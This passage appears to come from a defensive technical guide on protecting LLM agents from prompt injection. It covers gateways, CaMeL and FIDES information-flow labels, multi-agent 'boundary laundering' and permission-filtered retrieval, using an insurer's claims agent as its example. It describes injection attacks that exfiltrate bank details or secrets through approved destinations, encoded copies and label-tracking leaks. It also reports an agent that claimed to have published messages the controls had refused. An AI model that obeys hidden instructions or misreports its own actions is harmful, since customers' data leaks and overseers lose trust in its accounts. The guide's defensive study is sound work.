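Large companies use this design. The Agentic AI Foundation's *AI Governance in Regulated Industry* describes how the payments company MoonPay put more than 200 MCP servers and 60,000 agent sessions under central control. MoonPay wrote the account with the vendor of its control software, so it is better evidence that a company can operate such a system than that the system stops attacks.

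A small organisation can get much of the protection without a central runtime. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (Liu, 2026) describes two independent systems that enforce the same eight security properties. One ran everything in a central runtime, while the other divided the checks between a gateway and the service behind it. Both blocked all 18 modelled violations and completed all 25 legitimate workflows. Liu designed the systems and the cases together, so the perfect scores matter less than the agreement between the two systems, which suggests that the protection comes from the checks rather than from the central runtime. An insurer with one agent and three tools, for example, could put most of those checks in the tools.

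### What GatewayBench measured

A gateway also determines which tool descriptions the model reads, which affects security even when nobody has written a policy. *GATEWAYBENCH* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) compared seven widely used gateways. Four of them, including LiteLLM and Amazon's AgentCore, send the model one flat list of every available tool at each step. The other three give the model a few tools for searching or browsing, which it uses to find the rest as needed.

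The main experiments used 450 tasks in customer management, finance and travel. A third were ordinary, a third contained an attack in the user's prompt, and a third contained an indirect attack, where the malicious instructions were either in a tool or in data that the agent's environment returned.

With GPT-5.4, the stronger of the two models in the study, indirect attacks succeeded 47.2% of the time on average through the flat gateways and 30.9% through the on-demand ones. The agents completed similar shares of the ordinary tasks, 87.2% and 85.1%.

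Almost all of that gap came from malicious tools. When the instructions were in returned data, the two kinds of gateway differed by at most about three points. An on-demand gateway gives a malicious tool fewer chances to get its description into the context, but it passes on a customer's e-mail like any other gateway. The choice of gateway would therefore make little difference to the windscreen attack. The insurer would benefit from an on-demand gateway mainly if it connected tools from outside suppliers.

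The averages also hide large differences between products. Among the on-demand gateways, attacks through tools succeeded about 20% of the time with Bifrost and 41% with Enkrypt. Bifrost shortens tool descriptions to save tokens, which often cut off the malicious part. With the weaker GPT-5.1, the on-demand gateways appeared safer still, but ordinary task success fell to 47.5%, which suggests that some attacks failed only because the agent could not find its tools.

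Zheng and colleagues then added up to 1,500 irrelevant tools. With GPT-5.4 and all 1,500 added, the flat gateways used 233.3k tokens per turn because every request includes the full tool list, while the on-demand gateways used 12.6k. Without the extra tools, the flat gateways used slightly fewer tokens than the on-demand ones and finished in 20.8 seconds on average, compared with 30.1. The insurer's agent has only three tools, so the insurer has no reason to make it search for them.

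Every gateway ran in its default configuration, and the main results come from a single run. These results show the effect of how a gateway presents tools, but they do not test strict policies. A rule confining the agent to one customer's claim would have applied whichever tool list the model had read.

### Calls that go around the gateway

A gateway can refuse only the calls that reach it. If the agent has a command line and can find a database password, it can query the claims without using the gateway. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent's proxy version does not cover tools built into the agent. Their alternative embeds the check in the agent's code, which covers those tools but requires the developer's cooperation. Google's check does not evaluate responses that the model streams piece by piece.

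People also bypass gateways. Kumar and colleagues found that the hard part was getting every team to route its server through the gateway instead of building its own login. The login standards themselves were mature and well supported.

The remedy is to close the other routes. In *Mandato*, the tool servers accept connections only from the proxy, which proves its identity with a certificate. If the insurer's database does the same and the agent's machine holds no database key, a query sent around the gateway fails. This works only for systems that the insurer controls, because public websites accept connections from anyone. An agent with a browser or a command line therefore still needs a sandbox and limits on its outgoing connections. InfoQ's *Securing MCP in Production* argues more broadly for enforcement beyond the gateway.

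### An approved address and a stolen secret

The reply with twenty strangers' bank details went to an approved address. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) summarises this problem as "destination authorization is not payload authorization" and tests it with a coding agent on small repository tasks, some of which required an upload to an approved service. The agent ran in a sandbox without network access, and a program outside the sandbox sent the requests that the rules allowed. In some runs, hidden instructions told the agent to include a secret.

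Their larger set of runs gave these results:

| Controls | Attack runs that caused harm | Legitimate runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox without network access | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| Sandbox, with uploads to approved destinations | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| The same, plus a search for lines from the secret file | 2 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

Cutting off the network prevented all the harm but also blocked every legitimate upload. Allowing approved destinations restored those uploads but let secrets out with them. The search for secret lines failed when the agent sent only the secret's value, without the label that preceded it in the file. In a separate test, an encoded copy also got through.

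Singh and Srinivasa then tried permitting only a few exact messages. This stopped both attacks, but it also stopped both harmless uploads, because the agent had typed a line break as a backslash and the letter n. Accepting either form of line break let the harmless uploads through and still stopped the attacks. After each of the four refusals under the exact rule, the agent reported that it had published the message. An insurer should therefore rely on the gateway's log, not the agent's account, for what was sent.

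The study used one small model and a handful of tasks, each run twice under every set of controls. It shows that this kind of leak happens, but not how often it would happen elsewhere. Liu identifies the same limit in such controls, noting that permissions for individual calls cannot inspect sensitive content passed as an ordinary argument to an authorised destination.

A list of exact messages would not work for claims replies, which differ with every customer. The insurer could write templates and let the model fill in a few fields, but that would be a step towards the orchestrated design.

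The rules can also depend on what the agent has already read. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) label each tool and record how information flows between calls. The insurer could then require a clerk's approval for any reply once the agent has opened somebody else's claim. Liu also tested sealed reads, in which the agent receives a reference to data that it can pass to an approved tool but can't open. A refund tool could receive a bank account number this way. But the agent can't summarise an assessor's report that it can't open, so the method only suits data the model doesn't need to read.

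Google uses a second model to check each proposed tool call against the user's request and rules written in plain language. In Google's example, a finance team's agent may send unreleased quarterly results only to company addresses. The second model allows an e-mail to the controller and blocks one to an outside investor. It also blocks a deletion requested by hidden text in a planning document, because the user never asked for it. A check like this might well catch an answer about a windscreen that included twenty sets of bank details.

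The judge might also miss them. A Google engineer told Help Net Security that verdicts may vary, and recommended a trial period before enforcement and the use of other controls as well. The judge also bases its decision partly on the conversation, which may contain the attacker's text. Xiang and colleagues accept that some security decisions need a model, but would show it only narrow, structured inputs. The insurer would therefore use fixed rules for the claim, the address and the refund limit, and a judge only for the wording of the reply.

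### All the keys in one place

The gateway has to hold the keys itself to keep them away from agents. Kumar and colleagues' gateway stores employees' tokens and service-account keys for dozens of systems. An intruder who takes it over, with an administrator's password or through a malicious software update, could use all of them and perhaps change the gateway's rules.

Without a gateway, keys would be spread across laptops and configuration files, where they are easier to steal and harder to revoke, but each theft would usually expose only one system. A gateway makes theft less likely if the company guards it well, but a successful theft does much more damage.

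The harm an intruder can do through the gateway depends on the systems behind it. Kumar and colleagues leave decisions about individual records to those systems, and *Bounded Agents* also treats the gateway as an addition to the systems' own checks. If the insurer gives its gateway one database account that can open every claim, an intruder can open every claim too. If the database instead requires a short-lived token for a particular customer, the intruder can reach only the records of customers whose sessions are open, provided that the gateway cannot issue new tokens itself. AWS sets up authentication separately for each system behind its gateway, which makes it easier to revoke one key without affecting the others.

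If a gateway refuses all calls when it fails, every agent behind it stops too. An hour's outage is acceptable for the claims mailbox, but a company that also sends urgent payments through the gateway will need a standby gateway.

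## The orchestrated design: a program runs the task and calls the model

In the orchestrated design, an ordinary program controls the steps, so the model chooses far less than it does in the gateway design, where a gateway checks calls the model has already chosen.

### A fixed workflow for the claims mailbox

In the simplest version, programmers write every step in advance and there is no agent loop. When an e-mail arrives, the insurer's program finds the sender's claim. It then uses the model to classify the e-mail as a question about a claim's progress, a complaint that the insurer paid too little, or something else. The program accepts only those three answers.

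For a question about progress, the program calls the model again with the e-mail and the status of that one claim, and sends the resulting draft to the address on file. For a complaint about money, the model extracts the sum the customer says is missing. The program compares it with the amount the assessor approved and pays any real shortfall of up to £50. All other mail goes to a clerk.

The burst-pipe customer still gets her £30, and the program has no step that fetches twenty claims when it handles the windscreen e-mail. The hidden text in that e-mail could still make the model return the wrong category, and the program would then follow the wrong branch. The text could also change the wording of the letter to the man who wrote the e-mail, but that letter can contain only what the program supplied and whatever the model makes up.

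The drawback is that the program can't handle anything its programmers did not foresee. A customer who asks about his windscreen and mentions that he has moved house gets an answer only about the windscreen, until somebody writes and tests a branch for changes of address. If most of the mail ends up with the clerk, the insurer has paid a lot for a program that does little more than sort mail.

deVadoss (2026), in *Designing Intelligent Enterprise Agents*, would not call this program an agent, because he reserves the word for software that accepts a goal and chooses among actions. The insurer just needs its mail answered, and for routine questions a fixed workflow may be enough.

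### Six patterns and one rule

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six ways to limit what a model can do after it reads hostile text. They think a general-purpose agent is unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while agents and their defences depend on the current class of language models, so they deliberately give up some generality in their patterns.

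- In the action-selector pattern, the model translates a request into one of several predefined actions and never sees the result.
- In plan-then-execute, the model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any outside data. A hostile calendar entry could then change the text of an e-mail to the user's boss but could not add another e-mail.
- In map-reduce, a separate model call reads each document and returns something tightly limited, such as whether the file is an invoice. Ordinary code or another model then combines the answers.
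- In the dual LLM pattern, one model plans and uses tools without reading untrusted text, and another reads that text without having any tools.
- In code-then-execute, the model writes a program for the task, which can call tools and use other models to process untrusted text.
- In context-minimisation, the software turns the user's request into a query and then deletes the request from the context. A customer who slips a demand for a discount into a question about car prices can't influence the wording of the quote.

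In all six, once a model has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also want the output to be safe, so the insurer's program should strip links and images from every draft.

Taken literally, the rule would forbid the insurer's refunds, because the mailbox exists so that a stranger's e-mail can lead to a payment. The fixed workflow lets the e-mail trigger a refund decision but bases that decision on data the stranger does not control, in this case the assessor's figure.

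### The dual LLM pattern

A fixed workflow needs a programmer for every new kind of task. The dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, has a model work out the steps instead and keeps that model from seeing any text that could corrupt them.

The privileged model, or planner, receives the user's request and selects which tools to call. When the task involves untrusted text, it passes that text to a quarantined model for processing. Conventional software stores the quarantined model's answer in a variable. The planner can refer to the variable by name, for instance as the body of an e-mail, but never receives its contents. The software inserts the value only when it makes the tool call.

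Hidden instructions therefore never reach the model that chooses the tools, but they can still corrupt the values that those tools receive. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent's plan is to read the messages in a chat channel, have a quarantined model extract Bob's e-mail address from them, and send a message about a meeting to that address. If an attacker has posted a false address for Bob, the agent follows the plan correctly but sends the message to the attacker.

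### CaMeL: a program with a label on every value

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, adds a defence against corrupted values. As Nikolaou and colleagues describe it, the planner sees only the trusted request and writes its plan in a restricted form of Python. A conventional software interpreter runs the plan line by line, calls the tools and passes untrusted text to the quarantined model.

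The interpreter also attaches two labels to every value, one for its sources and one for who may read it. When the program computes a new value from existing ones, the interpreter derives the new value's labels from theirs. Before each tool call, it runs a policy, a short function that checks the tool, the arguments and their labels and returns a decision with a reason. In the example with Bob, a policy could refuse any recipient address that came from the channel.

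Suppose the insurer's standing instruction is to answer each windscreen e-mail and say how long such claims usually take. From that instruction alone, the planner might write this:

```
email  = read_next_email()
claim  = find_claim(email.sender)
recent = latest_claims("windscreen", 20)
reply  = ask_quarantined_model(
           "Answer the question. Say how long such claims take.",
           email.body, claim, recent)
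send_reply(claim.address, reply)
```

The function `find_claim` returns only the fields that the customer may see, and the mail server has verified the sender. The interpreter would then hold these labels:

| Value | Where it came from | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| `email.body` | The customer | The insurer and the customer |
| `claim` | The claims database | The insurer and the customer |
| `recent` | The claims database | The insurer only |
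| `reply` | The customer and the claims database | The insurer only |

The label on `recent` follows from the labels on the twenty claims. Each claim is readable by the insurer and one policyholder, but no policyholder may read all twenty, so only the insurer may read the whole set. The reply draws on that set, so it has the same restriction.

The quarantined model now receives the white paragraph, together with twenty strangers' records that the planner had fetched for a legitimate reason. Suppose the model follows the instruction and writes out all the bank details. When the program reaches its last line, the interpreter runs the insurer's policy for `send_reply`, which requires that the address come from the claims database and that the person at that address be allowed to read the text. The address meets the first condition, but the customer is not among the text's permitted readers,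 so the interpreter refuses the call before anything is sent.

The gateway's rule about addresses let this same reply through. CaMeL's labels also cover the message's contents. They still apply if the model rewords or encodes the bank details, because the interpreter never searches the text for those details.

The same label would also block a legitimate reply. If the quarantined model ignored the white paragraph and wrote that such claims take about nine days, the interpreter would still block the sentence because the model had read the twenty claims in that call. The insurer could have ordinary code calculate the average and mark only that number as safe to release. Without the line that fetches `recent`, the reply would draw only on the customer's own data and could be sent.

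### FIDES: secrecy and trust

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system built around a normal agent loop. The model chooses one step at a time instead of writing a whole program in advance, which makes FIDES a hybrid of the orchestrated and proxy designs.

In FIDES, each piece of data has one label for secrecy and another for trust. When a tool returns data that is more secret or less trusted than what the model has already seen, FIDES can store it in a variable and show the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool, query a quarantined model about it, or open it. Opening it adds its contents to the model's context, and everything the model does afterwards carries their lower trust or higher secrecy.

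Before each tool call, a policy engine checks the labels. One basic policy permits a consequential action only if the model chose it in a trusted context. Another allows data to be sent out only if every recipient is permitted to read it.

The secrecy check also catches honest mistakes. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an agent replies to Alex's unanswered e-mails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't entitled to see the figures yet, has written too. A reply based on both e-mails can be read only by people allowed to read both ({Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}), so the agent can't send it to Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco into her e-mail, the agent could send the reply.

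FIDES can also let a small amount of untrusted information influence the plan. The planner can require the quarantined model to answer yes or no, or to choose from a fixed list. A choice among *n* options carries at most log₂ *n* bits, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit and a choice among four kinds of claims e-mail at most two. That is too little to carry an injected instruction, so the insurer's policy could let the planner read the category and act on it. Costa and colleagues describe this feature but left it out of the version they tested because most of the test tasks did not need it.

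### A guarantee that does not depend on the model

The best argument for these systems is that they still work when an attacker manipulates the model. With CaMeL, the insurer can assume that the attacker controls everything the quarantined model outputs. Even then, the attacker's two hundredth e-mail is no more likely to add a tool call than the first.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof for a small case of this kind. An agent with CaMeL-style labels holds private notes and reads a public e-mail, and its plan ends by sending an answer that may draw on both. The interpreter blocks every such message. The proof holds for every possible behaviour of the quarantined model, so the result does not depend on how gullible that model is.

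CaMeL provides two guarantees. The first is control-flow integrity, which *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines as confining the agent's tool calls to a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. The second is that every call complies with the organisation's policies. If the insurer writes no policies, only control-flow integrity remains, and the false address for Bob works again.

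These guarantees also assume that the plan is sensible. Even without an attacker, a planner that misreads the insurer's request can write a bad program, and the interpreter will run it if the policies allow it.

### Wrong answers and steered branches

Neither guarantee ensures that the reply is true. The white paragraph could tell the quarantined model to write that the insurer has rejected the claim. The false letter would still go out, because the customer is allowed to read his own claim and the address is correct. In this example the attacker is the customer, so he would deceive only himself, but a garage could put the same text in an invoice that the customer forwards. Costa and colleagues make the same point about a malicious e-mail that causes a summary to be empty. A stricter policy could require the content to be trusted too, but then the agent couldn't quote anything a customer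 had written.

An attacker can also use hidden text to control which branch of the plan runs. If the plan pays a refund when the quarantined model reports a complaint and sends a status letter otherwise, an attacker can get the refund by making his e-mail look like a complaint. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering and do not count it as a breach, because both branches were in the plan. The insurer should therefore check that every branch is safe for a hostile customer to choose, as it would with a fixed workflow.

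### Policies and labels that are wrong

An interpreter enforces whatever policy it is given, so a flawed policy can block legitimate actions and allow harmful ones. Xiang and colleagues criticise the rule that CaMeL used for bank transfers in tests. Roughly, the rule required that the recipient come from the user alone and be allowed to see the payment details. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill that arrived by e-mail, the rule blocks the payment because the payee's details come from the bill. If the user asks the agent to repay Joe for some flowers, the agent may look up the price on a web page, and a hostile page can inflate the amount. The rule permits that payment because it checks the source of the recipient but not the source of the amount.

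The insurer's refund policy should therefore require the amount to come from the assessor's record, as well as capping it at £50.

Labels can also be wrong. An insurer might label its whole claims database as trusted because it owns the database, but the database contains descriptions that customers typed. A customer can hide an instruction in a description months before an agent reads it, and the system will then treat that instruction as trusted.

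A CaMeL policy also examines one call at a time, so rules about the whole task are awkward to state. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, checks the plan before it runs. It maps every path the planner's program could take, and a program called a model checker searches the map for paths that break a logical rule. The insurer could require that every e-mail be either answered or referred to a clerk. If a path leaves an e-mail with neither outcome, the planner receives that path as a counterexample and tries to repair the plan before the agent opens any mail. CaMeLoT simplifies loops to check them, so it also rejects some safe plans.

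### Leaks that labels miss

Information can escape without anyone copying it. Suppose a program sends a customer a thank-you note only if his secret fraud flag is set. The note doesn't contain the secret, but the customer learns from its arrival that the insurer suspects him.

CaMeL blocks the obvious form of this, because a call that depends on a secret condition inherits the secrecy. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found a less obvious form that gets through. Applied to the fraud flag, it looks like this:

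```
notify = True
temp   = True
if claim.fraud_flag:  temp = False
if temp:              notify = False
if notify:            send_reply(claim.address, "Thank you.")
```

When the flag is set, `temp` becomes false and secret. The program then skips the line that would have changed `notify`. CaMeL raises a variable's label only on a branch the program takes, so `notify` stays true and public, and the note goes out. When the flag is not set, `notify` becomes false and no note goes out, so the customer learns the flag's value in either case.

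An attacker can't easily exploit this in CaMeL, because the planner that writes the program never receives the attacker's text. But the planner could write this kind of code by accident, and anyone relying on the labels would then be falsely reassured.

Garby and colleagues also found a leak in the loop that restarts CaMeL after a failure. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit. The loop runs outside the part of the system that tracks labels, and a program that keeps retrying can extract an entire secret. They built an alternative interpreter and gave a machine-checked proof that secrets do not affect what outsiders see, except through whether a program finishes and where a programmer explicitly allows it.

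FIDES deliberately offers a weaker guarantee. It tracks only direct copying, so someone who can watch which tools the agent calls may still infer something about secret data from the order of the calls. Costa and colleagues considered a stricter guarantee but rejected it as impractical because it would forbid almost any public action after the agent had read a secret.

According to *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, a refused tool call can also reveal private data to an attacker who sees its arguments, but not to one who sees only the tool's name. An insurer that uses an outside company to monitor errors should therefore send that company only the names of the refused tools.

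### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

Some tasks cannot be planned until the agent has read some data. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes the central case, in which untrusted data specifies the sequence of actions. The planner would have to read that data to know what to do, which would break the isolation that protects the plan.

How often this happens depends on the work. Costa and colleagues judged that 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 44% of its banking tasks depended on data in this way. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES deliberately blocks most of those.

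A fixed plan also copes badly with ordinary errors. In an example from Xiang and colleagues, an agent plans to fetch last week's sales from a billing system, but the system's owner has since moved the data. A direct agent would read the error, look up the new address and carry on, while an agent with a fixed plan fails every time. The planner can add branches for a few expected errors, but nobody can list in advance everything that might go wrong while debugging a program.

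Even a predictable task requires the planner to write code for data it has not seen. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a full description of each tool's output to its documentation, because the planner could not otherwise identify which fields to use. This is a modest job that an organisation does once for each tool.

The claims mailbox is as awkward for CaMeL as it was for Progent, and a useful plan would need a branch for every common kind of request. Such a plan would look much like the fixed workflow, which a programmer could write and test once instead of having a model write it for each e-mail. The insurer would gain CaMeL's labels, but it could add those to its own workflow.

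### The enterprise form

Large organisations often want the model to choose each step instead of following a fixed plan, but to control nothing else. *A Reference Architecture for Integrating Agentic AI into Enterprise Software* (Yu, Rabhi and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system. It divides the work into ten responsibilities, including coordination, access to models, stored knowledge and the execution of actions. The model selects the next step and generates text, while conventional software handles access control, retrieval, execution and every safeguard.

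One test of the idea used an agent that analyses the carbon intensity of investment portfolios and checks proposed trades against a fund's rules. In one run, a manager asked about the carbon intensity of four semiconductor holdings. The model requested the definition of the measure, then a figure for each company, and then the total. The program, rather than the model, collected the numbers for the total from earlier results and passed them to the calculating service.

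One company's revenue was missing, so the service calculated the result for the remaining 80% of the portfolio, and the answer named the excluded company. Before the manager saw the answer, the program checked that every number in it appeared in her question or in a service's result. Over 21 runs, the program sent back four drafts that contained figures the model had calculated itself.

Trades had stricter controls. The model could submit a trade, but conventional software repeated the compliance check and held any trade that broke the fund's rules. Only a compliance officer who had not submitted the trade could approve an exception.

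The insurer could divide the work the same way. Its program would tie each session to one claim, and the model would choose between looking something up, drafting a reply and requesting a refund. The refund code would take the amount from the assessor's record. A number check would catch a reply that promised £500 when the record showed £30, but it would not prevent disclosure. If the program had fetched a stranger's claim, the stranger's account number would pass the check because it would appear in a genuine result.

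This arrangement gives a weaker guarantee than CaMeL because the model sees tool results before it chooses the next step, so hidden text in them can influence that choice. Safety therefore depends on the limits placed on each action. Yu and colleagues tested their limits with attacks such as a forged login and an unauthorised approval, and the limits blocked them. They did not measure resistance to prompt injection, and their prototype recorded approved trades without placing them. They also warn that separating responsibilities does not by itself prevent a hosted model's provider from receiving data.

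The separation has a price in complexity. The question about four holdings took 27 exchanges between components.

### Several agents are not a safeguard

Many companies divide a task among specialised agents. A coordinating agent takes the request and delegates parts of it to others, each with a few tools. The insurer might have one agent for reading mail, another for looking up claims and a third for sending replies. This looks safer because the agent that reads strangers' mail can't open the database.

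But the agents exchange messages. If the mail agent includes the white paragraph in its summary, the claims agent is likely to follow it because it comes from a trusted agent.

Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that this can happen even when CaMeL protects every agent. They asked a coordinating agent to summarise all job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. A database agent fetched the records, one of which contained an instruction to e-mail the data to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinator both kept to their plans, because their planners never received the records. The coordinator then inserted the summary into its request to a notification agent. That agent's planner treated the whole request, including the hidden instruction, as trusted and added a step that e-mailed the applicants' data to the attacker.

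Peters-Gill and colleagues use the term "boundary laundering" for untrusted data becoming a trusted instruction as it passes from one agent to the next. To prevent this, they split each request into an instruction part and a data part. The interpreter never puts anything that came from a tool in the instruction part, and the receiving planner can refer to the data by name but can't read it. In their tests, this stopped every attack that had succeeded against individually protected agents.

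Protecting each agent separately is still worthwhile. It stopped a different attack, in which instructions in public data direct a database agent to open a private table, because the attack depended on changing that agent's own plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues' proof covers only agents arranged in a hierarchy. Agents that share a memory or message each other freely would need the same separation on every channel.

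Specialising agents without enforcing their limits protects data even less. *Queen-Bee Agents* (Zhang and Liaotian, 2026) presents a system in which a coordinator gives each specialised agent a written list of tools and limits. With its policy checks on, the system blocked every forbidden request for financial data or another client's data. Without the checks, it still had specialised agents but blocked none of these requests, the same result as a single agent with broad access. The 59 tasks were synthetic, but in this comparison all the blocking came from the policy checks rather than the division of labour.

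deVadoss warns that companies may repeat their experience with microservices, when many of them split software into small parts and ended up with something slower and harder to run. Too many small agents can mean inconsistent permissions, scattered memories and mistakes that pass from one agent to the next. He recommends starting with one supervised agent and splitting it only for a lasting reason, such as different owners, different data or different authority to act. The insurer has such a reason if the refund system belongs to its finance department. It has no such reason for giving the mail reader and the letter writer separate names.

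### Adoption so far

In May 2026 Microsoft added one of these methods, FIDES, to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents, as an experimental feature that developers must switch on. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) demonstrates it with an agent that sorts bug reports. A public report contains a hidden instruction to read a file of passwords and post them as a comment. The agent may read the file, but doing so marks its context as private, and the framework then blocks the public comment or asks a person to approve it. By default, the main model doesn't see the report's text and works through a quarantined model.

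GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the command line, also has experimental support. GitHub's MCP server can label its results, marking content from a public repository as public and untrusted. Copilot CLI enforces policies only for selected tools from that server and does not yet support other servers. Codex and Claude Code instead rely mainly on the sandboxes, permission rules and reviewer models described earlier.

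A company trying the Agent Framework version of FIDES should check its defaults first because, as Microsoft acknowledges, a tool without a label counts as trusted and public. If the insurer's developers labelled the mailbox but forgot to label the claims database, FIDES would treat every customer's bank details as public and allow them to be sent outside the company.

The framework also keeps the most restrictive label for the rest of a run. Once a stranger's e-mail enters the context, the framework treats every later action in that run as untrusted, and the agent repeatedly asks for approval. This is another reason for the insurer to start a new session for each e-mail.

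## Whose permissions apply and what data the model sees

Most of the controls described so far act on a tool call after the model has read data. The insurer could also keep data out of the model's context. Security engineers disagree about whether this is necessary or whether controlling the agent's actions is enough.

*Bounded Agents* argues for controlling actions. As with Willison's three properties, the danger lies in combining private data with a way to send it out. The proposed gateway therefore records the session and blocks certain combinations, such as sending an outside message after reading confidential data, even if it would allow either action alone.

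The evaluation inserted the attacker's tool call directly into each run, so it did not depend on fooling a model. In the four domains of AgentDojo, the controls cut the rate of successful data theft from between 75% and 100% to zero. They also reduced the share of tasks that agents completed, by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another.

Banning that combination outright would shut down the claims mailbox. To keep it running, the insurer would have to distinguish between reading the customer's own claim and reading any other claim, and forbid replies only after the agent has read another claim. If the insurer can make that distinction, it could just as well withhold the other claims from the agent.

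Arceo and Narsing assume that a model may leak anything in its context, so they would withhold sensitive data from it. One reason to do this is that the model's provider receives a copy of the data, which a rule about outgoing e-mail does not prevent. Another is that a check on outgoing text has to recognise data that the model may have reworded or encoded, while a check on incoming data works on the original record, with its owner's name attached. CaMeL's labels solve the problem of recognising altered data, but the provider still receives a copy.

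### One agent, three possible accounts

How much the agent can read depends first on whose permissions it uses. Suppose the insurer has 200,000 claims on file, a clerk is responsible for 400 of them, and the windscreen e-mail is about one.

With a shared service account, the agent signs in under its own name for all its work, and the account can open every claim. An attacker who hijacks one session can read all 200,000. The database log records the same account name for every read, so an investigator has to compare the log's times with those in the mailbox to work out which e-mail caused which read. Even this comparison may fail if two agents share the account. OpenAI advises companies not to give agents shared or long-lived credentials.

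The agent can instead use the permissions of the clerk who started it. A hijacked session can then read 400 claims, or 0.2% of the total, and the clerk can't use the agent to open files that she may not open herself. But whoever hid the text in the windscreen e-mail asked for only twenty claims, and the clerk's 400 are enough to supply them. Her permissions are broader than the agent needs, because they have to cover months of work and the agent is handling one e-mail.

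This arrangement also makes the log misleading, because the clerk's name appears beside reads she never asked for. Partly for this reason, OpenAI wants agents to have identities separate from those of employees. The arrangement also leaves the agent without permissions to use at night, when the mailbox is open but no clerk has signed in.

OpenAI's guide describes a third option, a short-lived credential issued for a task. When the task starts, software creates a token tied to the person or system that started it, the running agent and a permitted purpose. The harness exchanges this token for a narrower one that works briefly on a particular resource. For the windscreen e-mail, the insurer's program would match the sender to his claim and issue a token that opens only that claim for, say, ten minutes.

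If a clerk started the task, the agent's access is the overlap between what the agent may handle (200,000 claims), what the clerk may open (400) and what the task concerns (one). *Bounded Agents* applies the same rule each time one agent delegates to another:

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

S₁ is the first agent's permission, and S₂ is the permission attached to the second agent's role. Each covers resources (R), types of action (A) and classes of data (D), and the second agent gets only what appears in both S₁ and S₂. X is the set of forbidden combinations, and the second agent inherits those from both permissions. A sub-agent can therefore never do more than the agent that called it.

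Common login standards provide only part of this. OAuth token exchange, a standard way to swap one token for another, can record that a clerk authorised a coordinator, which then called a mail agent. It does not work out narrower permissions at each step or take account of what the agent has already done, so the insurer would have to add both functions itself.

| Credential | Claims a hijacked session can read | What the database log records |
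|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | 200,000 | The agent's account |
| The clerk's own permissions | 400 | The clerk, whoever really opened the claim |
| Credential for user, agent and task | 1 | The clerk or mailbox program, the agent, the task and the claim |

The last row depends on who chooses the claim. If the model can request a token for any claim number, the white paragraph can lead it to request twenty tokens, and the log will show twenty normal-looking entries. As with the gateway's policy, ordinary software has to choose the claim first. Someone who forges a customer's address could still obtain that customer's claim, but only one customer at a time.

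Organisations also need a way to revoke short-lived tokens. OpenAI points out that stopping a task may leave a token valid at another service, and that revoking a credential does not stop work already under way. An incident team therefore has to stop the task and revoke the credential.

Some jobs involve more than one claim. An agent that helps a fraud investigator find the same photograph in several claim files may need to search thousands of them, and its task credential would have to cover them all. Controls on the agent's actions then matter much more, because the credential restricts so little of the data it can see.

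### Filtering before the model

The windscreen agent can look up a claim by number. Other agents have to search, often by retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds the passages most relevant to a question and adds them to the context. The search ranks passages by how well they match the question, regardless of who has permission to see them. If the burst-pipe customer asks how long her floor will take to dry, the best match may be an assessor's report on her neighbour's kitchen.

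Arceo and Narsing express the remedy as a set with two conditions:

{ d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit }

The search should return a document only if it is relevant enough to the question and the access policy permits the user to read it. Ordinary retrieval checks only relevance.

Their May 2026 study tested the second on shared infrastructure. A tenant is a customer or department that shares a system with others but should not see their data. The study used three invented tenants (finance, engineering and legal) with 100 documents each. It tested every configuration with 300 requests for another tenant's material and 90 additional questions containing injected instructions.

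| Where the loop ran | Filter | Injected questions that retrieved another tenant's data |
|---|---|---|
| Client | No | 72 of 90 |
| Client | Yes | 0 of 90 |
| Server | No | 56 of 90 |
| Server | Yes | 0 of 90 |

Without the filter, 98–100% of the 300 ordinary questions returned at least one passage belonging to someone else, a higher rate than for the attacks. An unfiltered search can therefore leak data even when nobody is attacking it. With the filter, none of the ordinary questions returned such a passage.

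The zeros are less impressive than they look, because the test mostly confirms that a conventional filter's code correctly compares an owner label with a user's identity. The study assumed correct labels and used a mock login, but labels and logins are the parts most likely to go wrong in a real company. The result does show that hidden instructions don't get past such a filter.

The filter added about 19 milliseconds, while a response from the hosted model took three to seven seconds. Running the loop on the server added about three seconds more and roughly halved the number of requests the system could handle at busy times, but it prevented a compromised client from skipping the filter.

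The permission filter also has to run during the search. Some databases can only filter afterwards, by removing forbidden passages from the list of best matches. This works in a small collection, but as the collection grew from 100 passages to 50,000, the share of relevant passages that remained in the top five fell from 100% to 0.2%, because other tenants' documents had filled the list before the filter removed them. An insurer that searched 200,000 claims this way would not leak data, but it would miss almost all the relevant claims. Arceo and Narsing recommend databases that apply permissions while searching.

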